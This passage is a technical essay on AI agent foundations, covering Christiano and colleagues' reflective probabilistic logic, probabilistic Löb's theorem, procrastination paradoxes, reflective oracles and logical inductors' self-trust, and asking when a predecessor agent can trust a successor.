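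P knows how the farms behave, so it must treat Q as an anti-expert about L and can't satisfy Reflection or Total Trust towards it. If Q has to bet at even odds, it bets against the glut when its forecast is 0.3 and on the glut when its forecast is 0.7, and loses both times. With a forecast of exactly 1/2, Q would also lose, because it would pay $0.49 for a $1 ticket on a glut that won't happen. P can still satisfy New Reflection, but that principle doesn't rule out anti-experts.

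### A language with its own probabilities

L is a relative of the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". Alfred Tarski used the liar to prove that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, a formula that applies to exactly the language's true sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) excerpts a paper by Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, later titled *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, which describes two standard responses. One is a tower of languages, each able to express truth only for the languages below it. The other allows some sentences to be neither true nor false. Christiano and colleagues object that the second approach leaves many sentences of interest undefined, not just the paradoxes. In the tower, a successor could never discuss its own opinions, which is a drawback for an agent assessing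 its successors.

Christiano and colleagues instead give every sentence a probability and let the language contain a symbol for those probabilities. Philosophers call such a symbol typefree because it applies to all sentences, including those that contain it. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) studies one in a language deliberately limited to that symbol and the vocabulary of logic and mathematics.

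Let Q be the successor's actual distribution, and let q be the symbol for Q within sentences. Q(A) is a number, while "q(A) < 0.3" is a sentence, which Q also gives a probability. Nothing so far requires Q and q to agree, so Q could give probability 1 to A and also to the sentence "q(A) ≠ 1".

*Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows that no distribution Q can meet the obvious requirement for connecting Q and q, which is that Q(A) lies between a and b if and only if Q assigns probability 1 to the sentence "q(A) lies between a and b". Let M be the sentence "q(M) is below 1". If Q(M) is below 1, the requirement implies that Q assigns probability 1 to M, which is a contradiction. If Q(M) is 1, then Q assigns probability 1 to "q(M) is below 1", so the requirement implies that Q(M) is below 1, which is also a contradiction.

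Christiano and colleagues keep only one half. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < Q(A) < b, then Q(a < q(A) < b) = 1.

We can call this the open-interval rule, since an open interval excludes its endpoints.

### How the rule handles L

Suppose Q(L) is 0.4. By the rule, Q assigns probability 1 to q(L) being below 1/2. That is what L states, so Q(L) should be 1. If Q(L) is 0.6, Q assigns probability 1 to q(L) being above 1/2, so Q(L) should be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 1/2.

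If Q were certain that q(L) was exactly 1/2, it would conclude that L was false, and the paradox would return. But the rule only makes Q certain that q(L) lies in open intervals around 1/2, such as 0.49 to 0.51 or 0.4999 to 0.5001. Every such interval includes values on both sides of 1/2, so Q can remain uncertain whether q(L) is below 1/2. It can give a probability of 1/2 to q(L) being very slightly below 1/2, and the same probability to its being at or above 1/2. L is the statement that q(L) is below 1/2, so its probability is also 1/2, as required.

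*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the example of someone considering the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." They can say they are about 30% confident that their probability for the sentence is slightly below 0.3 and about 70% confident that it is slightly above. They can still answer with a definite yes if asked whether it is above 0.2999.

The rule has a converse. If Q assigns positive probability to q(A) being between a and b inclusive, then Q(A) is in that range. Otherwise, Q would assign probability 1 to q(A) being outside it. Q can therefore describe its own probabilities as precisely as we like, but not always exactly. In the discussion of the announcement, one participant compared this to programming, where it is unwise to rely on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

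### Finding a distribution that describes itself

Christiano and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that some coherent distribution satisfies the rule for all sentences at once. A coherent distribution assigns weights to possible models and gives each sentence the total weight of the models in which it is true.

For any coherent distribution Q₁ that assigns probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic or set theory, every true statement of the form "Q₁(A) is between a and b" can be rewritten as a sentence about q. The coherent distributions that assign probability 1 to the axioms and to all of these sentences describe Q₁ correctly, though they may otherwise be quite unlike it. If Q₁ is one of them, it describes itself correctly, so it satisfies the open-interval rule.

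Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some distribution is in its own collection, under certain conditions. The space of coherent distributions must be non-empty, compact and convex, meaning that any mixture of two coherent distributions is also coherent. Each collection must be convex and contain at least one distribution. Each collection does contain one, because we can take a model of the axioms and let q stand for Q₁ in it.

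For the last condition, suppose a sequence of distributions approaches Q₁, and each is correctly described by the corresponding distribution in a second sequence. If the second sequence has a limit, that limit must describe Q₁ correctly. The condition holds when the descriptions use open intervals. If the probabilities for A approach 0.6, they eventually all lie between 0.5 and 0.7, so the distributions that describe them assign probability 1 to this, and so does their limit. The condition can fail with closed intervals. The numbers 0.59, 0.599 and 0.5999 approach 0.6 but are all below it, so the limit of the distributions that describe them need not assign probability 1 to the statement that A's probability is at least 0.6, even though this is true of Q₁.

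For L alone, a table can replace the theorem. Suppose Q₂ describes Q₁ correctly, either exactly or as the open-interval rule requires.

| Q₁(L) | Q₂(L) with exact knowledge | Q₂(L) with open intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

A distribution that describes itself must have Q₁(L) = Q₂(L). This never happens with exact knowledge, but with open intervals it happens when both values are 1/2.

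The proof shows that a suitable distribution Q exists but doesn't give a way to compute it, and no program can. If a program could compute Q, a second program could go through all the sentences in order, adopting each sentence or its negation so that everything adopted so far always had a positive joint probability. This would produce a consistent theory of arithmetic that proved or disproved every sentence and whose axioms a program could recognize. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem rules out such a theory. The argument relies on Q's coherence and doesn't use the open-interval rule, so Q would be uncomputable even if it didn't have to describe its own probabilities.

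### What the distribution cannot know about itself

Q satisfies the open-interval rule, but it cannot assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. If it assigned probability 1 both to that statement and to the coherence of its own probabilities, then by our earlier reasoning about L it would also assign probability 1 to q(L) being exactly 1/2. L is false if q(L) is 1/2, so Q(L) would be 0, although the rule requires 1/2.

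*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves that any coherent distribution satisfying the rule, such as Q, gives probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies the rule. A short argument for this uses the sentence M, "q(M) is below 1". If Q(M) were below 1, the rule would require Q to give M probability 1, which is a contradiction, so Q(M) must be 1. In any model where q is coherent and satisfies the rule, the same reasoning carried out inside the model shows that q(M) is 1, so M is false there. Since Q gives M probability 1, it gives all such models a total probability of 0.

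This ruled out a plan to strengthen such reasoners by starting with a distribution that assigns some probability to its own rule being true, then conditioning on the rule repeatedly to add more self-knowledge each time. The post also reports, without proof, that a coherent distribution can assign probability 1 to an inner version of the rule, but that it then fails to satisfy the rule itself.

Readers of the post considered a rule with a small margin of error, e. If q(A) is between a and b, Q would have to be almost certain only that q(A) is between a − e and b + e. Each instance of this rule follows from the open-interval rule, so Q is certain of each. But the researchers wanted Q to be certain of a single statement covering every sentence and every interval. One reader recalled that Christiano had a proof that this was impossible when e was small enough. According to another comment, someone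 should still check the argument and write it up.

A reasoner can perhaps be certain of a weaker property. A proof that its author described as not yet vetted indicates that, for each quantity in a large class, a distribution can correctly estimate its own expectation on average, and can be certain that it does. But the expectation identity also required only that a successor be right on average, and a successor could satisfy it while always favouring the wrong side of a coin.

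### Opinions about actions not taken

The open-interval rule also allows an agent to have bad reasons for avoiding an action. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* described an agent choosing between a certain 5 and a gamble that pays nothing if N is true and 10 otherwise. N is the sentence "the agent's probability for N is below 0.1". The rule gives N a probability of exactly 0.1, so the gamble should be worth 9.

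Yet the agent can satisfy the rule and still be certain that it will take the 5. Gambling then has a probability of 0, and another commenter confirmed that the rule does not constrain the agent's beliefs conditional on an action it is sure not to take. The agent can therefore believe that N would probably be true if it gambled, which would make the gamble worth less than 5, so it takes the 5, as it was certain it would.

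The gamble could also be a handover to a successor. A predecessor might be certain that it will keep control, believe that handing over would go badly, and keep control because of that belief. It would then never find out whether the successor would have done better.

### A probabilistic version of Löb's theorem

Even if a suitable distribution exists, something like Löb's theorem might still prevent an agent from trusting its equal. Stuart Armstrong examined this possibility in April 2013. He replaced "A is provable" with "q(A) is at least 1 − e" in the theorem's premise, "if A is provable, then A". The probabilistic version would state that, for any e below 1, a system that gives probability 1 to "if q(A) is at least 1 − e, then A" also gives probability 1 to A.

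Armstrong's first finding was that the usual proof fails. The classical proof relies on the fact that whatever is provable is provably provable. In the probabilistic version, if q(A) is at least 1 − e, the system can be nearly certain only that q(A) is at least 1 − e − d, where d can be as small as we like but must be above zero. The usual proof works only if d is exactly zero. Another proof might still succeed.

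His second finding was a counterexample that settles the question under two assumptions. First, if the system proves a sentence, it also proves that q gives that sentence a probability above any chosen number below 1. Second, the system proves that q(A) and q(not A) sum to 1 for any sentence A. Let F be the sentence "0 = 1".

1. The system proves that F is false.
2. By the first assumption, it proves that q(not F) is at least 0.99.
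3. By the second, it proves that q(F) is at most 0.01.
4. It therefore proves that q(F) is not at least 0.5.
5. An "if" sentence with a false condition is true, so the system proves "if q(F) is at least 0.5, then F".

The same steps work for any threshold above zero. If the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem held, the system would prove 0 = 1, which it refutes. So if the system is consistent, the probabilistic version is false. A distribution that satisfies the open-interval rule gives F a probability of 0, so it assigns probability 1 to the statement that q(F) is below 0.5 and directly provides the counterexample.

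A probabilistic reasoner can be certain that it gives 0 = 1 a low probability, whereas a proof-based system such as PA cannot prove that it doesn't prove 0 = 1.

But a predecessor needs assurance about sentences it has not settled, such as "the action that the successor will choose is safe". For an open question A, it needs P(A), conditional on Q(A) being at least 0.99, to be at least 0.99 as well. It should not be certain of A in that case, because it expects some sentences with that probability to be false. Neither of Armstrong's findings establishes this conditional bound. He did conclude that identical probabilistic systems could trust each other to within an arbitrarily small bound, but he added in the discussion that this would require a well-defined, computable distribution.

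In their introduction, Demski and colleagues summarise Armstrong's work as showing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and they say this suggests simpler results might be possible. This summary is accurate if they mean the probabilistic version of the theorem and we accept Armstrong's assumptions. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. Armstrong showed only that one way of deriving the obstacle fails. The ordinary theorem still applies to any formal theory such an agent uses, and showing that the agent can trust an equal requires a separate argument.

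Löb's theorem also settles some questions that the open-interval rule does not. Consider the sentence "This sentence is provable". It is equivalent to its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it is provable, and therefore true. In *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, qmaurmann (2014) sought a probabilistic version of the theorem in order to analyse a sentence of this kind. Let K be "q(K) is above 1/2". The open-interval rule allows Q(K) to be either 1 or 0, so it does not determine whether K is certainly true or certainly false under Q.

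K is like a bank that will survive if and only if a trusted forecaster gives it a better than even chance of surviving. P can satisfy Reflection towards either a successor that predicts survival or one that predicts collapse, because whichever one publishes its forecast will be right. Reflection therefore gives P no reason to choose the successor that saves the bank.

According to *Löb's theorem*, Payor's lemma is similar to the theorem but may allow a probabilistic version where the theorem does not. This is plausibly because the proof of Payor's lemma never uses the step from "provable" to "provably provable", where the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem loses precision.

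### The button again

An infinite sequence of agents can all leave the button unpressed, even under a distribution that satisfies the open-interval rule. Fallenstein made this argument in *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, a technical report mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014). The version below relies only on the open-interval rule and may differ from Fallenstein's proof.

Agents numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on all use the same distribution Q. Each presses the button unless it is confident enough that a later agent will. The required confidence is 1/2 for agent 1, 2/3 for agent 2 and 0.99 for agent 99, and it keeps rising toward 1 without reaching it.

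1. Suppose that, for some agent, Q gives a probability of only 0.9 to anyone after it pressing the button.
2. For agents further along the line, the probability that someone after them presses it can't be higher than 0.9, since fewer agents remain.
3. From agent 10 onwards, the required confidence is above 0.9. By the open-interval rule, Q is certain that those further agents see a probability below what they require, so it is certain that they press the button.
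4. Then the probability in step 1 should have been 1, not 0.9.

The same argument rules out every other probability below 1. For each agent, Q therefore assigns probability 1 to some later agent pressing the button. This gives every agent the confidence it requires, so nobody presses. Q also assigns probability 1 to each particular agent not pressing. It can do both without contradiction by giving all its weight to nonstandard models, in which the agent who presses has a number larger than every ordinary number.

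Requiring near-certainty does not help, because the agents get complete certainty. Making Q more accurate about any particular agent would not help either, because Q is already right about all of them.

The same problem affects reflective oracles, which researchers derived from Christiano's logic. A reflective oracle answers whether a program outputs 1 with probability above some number p, even if the program consults the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. A program can try to contradict the oracle by asking whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then doing the opposite. The oracle can then answer yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2.

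In the oracle's version of the button problem, an agent must press if the probability that a later agent will press is below 1. If that probability is 1, the agent may press or not. Let Bᵢ be the oracle's probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button. If Bᵢ were below 1, then Bᵢ₊₁, which covers fewer agents, would be below 1 too. Agent i would then have to press, which would make Bᵢ equal to 1. So Bᵢ is 1 for every agent.

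Suppose that no agent presses the button. Then Bᵢ must equal Bᵢ₊₁ for every i, which holds because both are 1. Each of the oracle's answers is consistent with the next, but none depends on anyone pressing the button. It would be equally consistent for agent 1, or agent 50, to press it. The oracle therefore permits procrastination, whereas the agents with rising thresholds must procrastinate.

A participant in the discussion of this result noted that researchers can build agents that do press the button, but that these agents lack the trust in their successors that made the logic and the oracles attractive. Fallenstein suggested considering only goals for which sufficiently late actions have little effect on the outcome, much the same remedy as for proof-based agents. If each delay halves the payoff, the first agent presses the button however sure it is that a later agent will, which provides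 the fixed starting point that the oracle's answers lacked.

### The rule as a basis for trust

The open-interval rule concerns the probabilities a distribution assigns to statements about its own probabilities, so on its own it gives P no reason to trust Q about anything else. A successor that reads the barometer backwards can satisfy the rule. P would still need to know how Q's probabilities relate to the weather, as it did under Reflection and Value.

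Knowing that Q satisfies the rule can make it harder for P to defer to Q. If P is certain that Q satisfies it, P can work out that Q(L) is 1/2 and that L is false. P then gives L a probability of 0 while Q gives it 1/2, and each is reasoning correctly from what it knows. P can assign L the same probability as Q only if P is as uncertain as Q has to be about whether Q satisfies the rule.

The rule allows Q very little doubt about what its individual probabilities are. A successor that can't tell whether its own probability of rain is 0.75 or 0.17 violates the rule. Yet Q must assign probability 0 to the general claim that it is coherent and satisfies the rule. A sensible reasoner with limited self-knowledge, by contrast, is unsure of particular judgements but may think its methods are broadly sound.

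The scheme handles sentences about the successor's own probabilities much better than the earlier criteria do. It lets Q give a consistent probability to every such sentence, including L. These sentences matter to a predecessor because agents act by comparing options. On the hay farm, "Q will cut tomorrow" is equivalent to "Q's probability of rain is below about 0.53". Demski and colleagues need a distribution that can reason about itself in this way for one of their theorems. They say that working within Christiano's framework would improve the theorem, but that it would still be somewhat unrealistic because the framework is not computationally feasible.

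The scheme also lets every agent in a chain use the same distribution, so each successor doesn't need a weaker theory than its predecessor. But in an endless chain, agents who know their own probabilities to any finite precision can still put off acting forever.

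## Reasoners that come to trust their later beliefs

Christiano and colleagues' distribution gives every sentence a probability at once, and no program can compute it. Real reasoners begin with poor opinions about hard questions and improve them by thinking. In the simplest case, the successor has the same evidence and way of reasoning as its predecessor but has been thinking for longer. A theory of such successors needs computable probabilities that improve over time.

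Suppose the hay farm has a slow forecasting program and a numbered file of old barometer readings. For each set of readings, the program outputs either "rain" or "dry". The code and the file determine its answer for set 500, so the farm agent could find that answer by running the program. Until then, the agent needs a probability for "rain", and it wants to know whether to trust the probability it will have after another hour of thought.

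### Why ordinary probability theory cannot describe this

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate the problem with the 87,653rd decimal digit of π. Let A be the sentence "This digit is a 7". If A is true, it follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies A. The rules of probability require a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so an agent that obeys them must be as sure of A as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If A is false, the agent must be equally sure that A is false. Either way, it can't give A a probability of 0.1, which is the sensible answer for someone who hasn't calculated the digit.

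The usual betting argument is just as demanding. A bookmaker who has worked out the digit can take money without risk from an agent who hasn't. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that only a logically omniscient agent could be safe from every such bookmaker. So if a sure loss always shows irrationality, an agent is irrational unless it has finished every possible calculation.

If we applied the rule about implication only after the agent had proved the implication, we would still need to know what its probabilities should be before then. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes an agent choosing whether to sort a particular set of data with quicksort or mergesort. Running both to compare them would defeat the purpose of choosing. A good reasoner should notice logical relationships, so that its probabilities for "the output is odd" and "the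 output is even" never add to more than 1. It should also notice frequencies, and give a distant digit of π a probability of about 0.1 of being a 7. MIRI had an algorithm for each ability, but the two were hard to reconcile. Logical induction provides both by changing which bookmakers the reasoner must avoid sure losses to.

### A market in sentences

A logical inductor produces a new set of probabilities each day, where a "day" is a stage of the computation. We treat the probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the inductor gives a sentence a probability of 0.4, anyone can buy shares in that sentence from the inductor, or sell them to the inductor, for $0.40 each.

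Meanwhile, a separate program called the deductive process reveals a growing list of theorems, adding a finite number each day and never withdrawing any. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that PA can prove in at most n characters. A proof of what the forecasting program outputs for set 500 has to record the program's whole run, so the proof is long and the result appears on the list late.

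A trader is a program that writes, for each day, a rule stating how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. The trader must be efficiently computable, meaning the time it takes to write the rule for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or 10n³. The rule must also be continuous, so that a very small change in prices changes the trade only slightly.

We judge a trader's performance by valuing its shares in every way consistent with the theorems revealed so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses under these valuations never exceed some fixed amount but its gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always $0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. If the deductive process reveals this theorem on day 20, the trader can never appear to have lost more than $10. After that, every share is worth $1, so the trader gains another $0.50 each day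 forever.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but can't prove either one. A trader who buys ten shares in A at $0.20 and ten in B at $0.30 spends $5. Once the deductive process reveals "A or B", the shares are together worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true.

Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them. An inductor can still lose a bet to someone who has spent years calculating a digit of π, but it can't keep losing without limit to a betting method that can be computed efficiently.

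### How the algorithm sets prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for every deductive process, there is a program whose prices satisfy the criterion. The program simulates the traders and searches for prices at which they have almost nothing to gain.

With one trader and one sentence, this is easy. Suppose the trader buys 10 × (0.6 − p) shares when the price is p. It buys one share at $0.50 and sells one at $0.70, so the program sets the price at $0.60, where the trader does nothing. With many sentences, the program has to find suitable prices for all of them at once. Consider a rule that adjusts each price by adding the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracting the number it would sell, while keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because the trader's rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At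 those prices, the trader only buys at $1 or sells at $0, and neither trade can make a profit.

The program searches for prices close enough to these that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which limits the trader's total gain to $1. The search could fail if trades did not have to vary continuously with prices. For example, a trader that bought one share whenever the price was below $0.50 and sold one otherwise would trade at every price.

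To deal with every trader at once, the program combines them into one. Each day it adds another trader from a list of all the efficiently computable ones. It makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy over its budget. It then adds up the copies' trades, multiplying those of trader k with budget b by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾. With these weights, the copies' combined losses can never exceed $2, so they can't cancel out gains that grow without limit. If any trader exploited the prices, the combined trader would too. But the program chooses prices at which the combined trader can't gain more than $1, so no trader can exploit them.

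### Learning ahead of the proofs

An inductor's probability for any sentence eventually settles. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying at the low points and selling at the high ones, as in Demski's argument for convergence. The final probabilities are also coherent. A program could get every provable sentence right in the end by waiting for its proof, but an inductor is more useful because it can learn patterns before the proofs arrive.

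Suppose that on day n someone asks whether the forecasting program will output "rain" or "dry" for set n, rather than crash. The program never crashes, but a proof of this for set n takes 2ⁿ days to appear. If the inductor kept giving these sentences a probability below 0.99, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and repeat this forever. So from some day on, the inductor gives each sentence a probability above 0.99 on the day someone asks about it, long before the proof appears. Its separate probabilities for "rain" and "dry" also add up to nearly 1. If the program outputs "rain" in 30% of cases and no efficient method can pick out cases where "rain" is more or less likely, the probability of "rain" approaches 0.3.

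An inductor can come to trust a formal theory in a similar way. For any computable function g, however fast it grows, an inductor that sees the theorems of PA becomes nearly certain by day n that no proof of a contradiction in PA has g(n) or fewer symbols. If ZFC is consistent, the inductor learns the same about ZFC, even though PA can't prove that ZFC is consistent. But the inductor never becomes certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction, however long. PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence, and the inductor's probability for it settles strictly between 0 and 1.

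A predecessor with such beliefs could be nearly certain that its successor would not find a contradiction in any given period. This assurance is weaker than what the proof-based agents needed, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. But the inductor learns this belief, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent it.

### No predictable change of mind

Let P be an inductor's probabilities on day n, and let Q be the same inductor's probabilities on a later day, f(n). Q is then a successor that differs from P only in having thought for longer and seen more theorems. The function f must be a deferral function, which means that f(n) is always greater than n and that a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Both n + 1 and 2ⁿ qualify. The time limit matters because a trader that plans to act on day f(n) must be able to recognise that day when it comes.

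The theorems about P and Q concern an endless list of questions, with question n asked on day n. An efficient program must be able to write out the questions, but answering them can take far longer. As n increases, P, Q and the question all change. The notation x ≈ y means that the gap between x and y shrinks to zero as n grows, and x ≳ y means that, for any margin, x eventually never falls below y by more than that margin.

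Suppose question n asks for the value of some quantity X between 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

E_P[X] ≈ E_P[E_Q[X]].

They call this theorem Expected Future Expectations. If question n asks instead whether a sentence A is true, it follows that

P(A) ≈ E_P[Q(A)],

which they call No Expected Net Update. This is the expectation identity that follows from Reflection, except that it holds only approximately, with an error that disappears over time. P can still be sure that Q will have a different opinion, for instance because Q will have calculated a digit that P can only guess. P just can't expect the change to be in a particular direction.

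A trading argument shows why. On day n, the inductor computes its expectation of Q(A) by averaging its probabilities for the n sentences "Q(A) is above 0", "Q(A) is above 1/n", "Q(A) is above 2/n" and so on. These probabilities are also the prices at which traders can buy shares in the sentences. With n = 10, a trader can buy a tenth of a share in each of the ten sentences. If Q(A) is 0.63, seven of them are true, so the bundle pays $0.70. Like the certificate in the betting argument for Reflection, the bundle pays Q(A) dollars, but with a rounding error of at most 1/n.

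Now suppose that, on infinitely many days, a share in A costs $0.40 and the certificate costs $0.60. A trader can do the following:

1. On day n, it buys a share in A for $0.40 and sells a certificate for $0.60, so it is $0.20 ahead.
2. On day f(n), it sells the share for Q(A) dollars, whatever that price turns out to be.
3. When the deductive process reveals what Q(A) was, the trader owes Q(A) dollars on the certificate.

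The last two amounts cancel, apart from the rounding error, so the trader keeps about $0.20 whether or not A is true. Until the certificate is settled, the trader could appear to have lost as much as $0.80, so it waits for each set of trades to finish before starting another. It then never risks more than $0.80 at a time, but its profits grow without limit, so it exploits the market. Since no efficient trader can exploit an inductor, the gap must eventually stay below $0.20. The same argument works for any smaller gap. If the certificate is cheaper than the share, the trader can reverse its trades.

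This is a sketch, modelled on Garrabrant and colleagues' informal arguments for simpler theorems. A rigorous version would need a trader that buys and sells gradually, because continuous rules don't allow abrupt decisions.

Van Fraassen's argument used the same trades, and critics objected that a sure loss doesn't show that the agent's present probabilities are at fault. That objection doesn't apply here, because the conclusion doesn't depend on a gap being irrational. The gap closes because the algorithm takes this trader into account when it sets its prices.

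### Trust above a threshold

The expectation identity alone would still allow P to expect a successor that always favours the wrong side of a coin. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger theorem, in which a weight w picks out some of the cases. The weight lies between 0 and 1 and can depend continuously on the inductor's prices up to day f(n). They show that

E_P[X × w] ≈ E_P[E_Q[X] × w].

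The earlier successor reports 0.1 if a coin has landed heads and 0.9 if it has landed tails. Let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and let w be 1 if the report is 0.9 and 0 if it is 0.1. X × w is always 0, because the report is 0.9 only when the coin has landed tails, but the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. An inductor can't keep expecting its later self to be wrong in this way over an endless list of such questions.

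The weight has to be continuous, so it can't pick out the cases in which Q(A) is above some number p by jumping from 0 to 1 at p. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use a soft threshold indicator, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a short distance δ. It is 0 if Q(A) is at most p, (Q(A) − p)/δ if Q(A) is between p and p + δ, and 1 above that. With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, a later probability of 0.69 gets a weight of 0, 0.72 gets 0.2, 0.75 gets 0.5, and anything from 0.8 up gets 1.

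Let S be this indicator, and let 1_A be 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call Self-Trust is

E_P[1_A × S] ≳ p × E_P[S].

Dividing both sides by E_P[S] gives, roughly, P(A | Q(A) > p) ≳ p. For example, even if P now gives A a low probability, its probability for A, conditional on later giving A a probability above 0.95, is about 0.95 or more. This inequality has the same threshold form as Simple Trust. The theorem with weights gives a similar result for estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1, much as Total Trust does.

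A sharp threshold would make the theorem false. Suppose A is a version of L, the sentence "Q(A) is below 1/2". Then P's probability for A given that Q(A) is at least 1/2 should be 0. The soft threshold avoids this conflict. For large n, the inductor's later probability for A is extremely close to 1/2, and P can't tell which side it will be on. If Q(A) is 0.50001 and δ is 0.01, the weight is only 0.001, so these cases hardly count. In Garrabrant and colleagues' informal description, P gives A a very low probability if it supposes that Q(A) is exactly 1/2, but a probability of about 1/2 if it supposes only that Q(A) is extremely close to 1/2.

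Self-trust therefore covers such sentences, which Total Trust can't cover, and still lets P think it knows better than Q when Q faces a paradox.

Dividing by E_P[S] hides what happens when P becomes more and more certain that Q(A) won't be above p. Both sides of the theorem then shrink to zero, so the theorem is true whatever P would believe if Q(A) were above p. Self-trust therefore doesn't cover later opinions that P considers almost impossible, which may include the biggest discoveries a successor could make.

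### What the inductor needs to know about itself

P can trust Q without predicting it. On day n, P can trust the probabilities it will have on day 2ⁿ, although it has no time to compute them. It needs a language that can express the definition of its own algorithm, and a deductive process that reveals facts about the algorithm's outputs. The trust comes from prices that traders can't exploit, much as its trust in PA did, so P doesn't need a proof that its later beliefs will be good.

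An inductor can also be very unsure of its own probabilities for a long time. Early on, it may have no idea whether its probability for some sentence is above 0.7. Garrabrant and colleagues show that, for any efficiently generated list of such questions, the inductor eventually becomes nearly certain of the right answer, except when its probability is very close to the threshold. The theorems therefore allow an inductor to be modest while it is learning, but not to stay in doubt about what its probabilities are. Unlike all the theorems about Value, they don't require P or Q to be coherent on any particular day.

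A long chain of successors is less of a problem here than it was for approximate versions of Value. If f(n) = n + 100, the theorem compares day n directly with day n + 100, so a hundred small errors don't have to be added up. But the time it takes for the error to become small may depend on f, and there is no single day after which P trusts all its later selves equally well. The theorems also don't settle whether a chain of agents would ever press the button, because a logical inductor forms beliefs but doesn't make decisions.

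### Limits of self-trust

All these guarantees hold only in the limit. We know the gap between P(A) and E_P[Q(A)] will eventually stay below 0.01, but we don't know when. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that their bounds on the speed of convergence are poor, and regard the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its probabilities on any finite number of days, for example by setting the probability of every sentence to zero on day 23. A program could therefore produce nonsense for a billion days and still satisfy the criterion. Someone who knows only that a program is a logical inductor has no reason to trust its probabilities on any particular day.

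The theorems are also of little use for a single question. If someone asks about the twin prime conjecture every day, the inductor's probability will converge, but this doesn't show that today's probability is close to the final one. The inductor learns whether to trust its later beliefs only by facing many similar questions.

The inductor's reasons for changing a belief are difficult to check. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is not very transparent. A change in price results from the combined trades of a huge number of programs, and there may be no short argument behind it.

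Self-trust also depends on the deductive process, which the inductor treats as a source of truth. Suppose the process reveals the theorems of the consistent but unsound theory described earlier, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". An inductor that learns from this process will become certain of this false axiom and will trust its later beliefs as much as any other inductor does.

Finally, the theorems are about the later beliefs that the algorithm's definition determines. In the discussion of radical probabilism, Demski pointed out that an inductor doesn't have the same trust in whatever beliefs its computer produces tomorrow, since a cosmic ray might corrupt the computation. Demski and colleagues make a similar separation in their work on trust, where they leave the hardware out of their description of an agent as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully. A physical agent would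 have to estimate the chance of a fault separately and correct for it, as in the earlier example of a successor whose reports might be worthless.

This limit is especially important for an agent considering a change to its own code. The theorems describe what the current algorithm would later believe, but after the change the computer will run a different one.

### Trust between different inductors

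Now let Q be a different logical inductor, offered to P as a replacement. Q may be better in that it meets a stricter version of the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues note that the criterion isn't tied to polynomial time, and that a stricter limit on the traders gives a "dumber" inductor that runs faster. Suppose no trader that needs at most about n² steps can exploit P, while no polynomial-time trader can exploit Q. Q may also have been running for much longer.

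One participant in the discussion of radical probabilism suggested that, for a logical inductor, a virtuous epistemic process is basically one that satisfies the logical induction criterion. This would have explained how a reasoner can recognise a virtuous process, a question Demski's account left open. Demski disagreed, replying that one logical inductor has no general reason to trust another, even one that has better beliefs because it has been thinking for far longer.

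The trading argument helps explain this. The trader made a safe profit because Q was the same market on a later day, so it could sell its share in A on day f(n) at exactly the price Q(A). If Q is a different inductor, P's market may never trade at Q's prices. A trader who buys A at $0.40 because Q gives it a probability of 0.6 can't count on selling at $0.60. It has to hold the share until A is proved or disproved, and it will lose money if Q was wrong.

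Where theorems do settle such questions, P can learn from Q's record. Demski said that inductors have reason to trust each other eventually on empirical matters, by which he meant those on which they get enough feedback. He said he was relying on an unpublished theorem, so readers can't check from his comment how much feedback is enough or how closely the inductors would agree.

A theorem in *Logical Induction* supports part of his claim. Suppose an efficient calculation can establish the answer to each question in a list before P has to deal with the next one. We can select questions from the list by any continuous rule based on P's prices. P's average probability on the selected questions then approaches the proportion of them for which the answer is yes.

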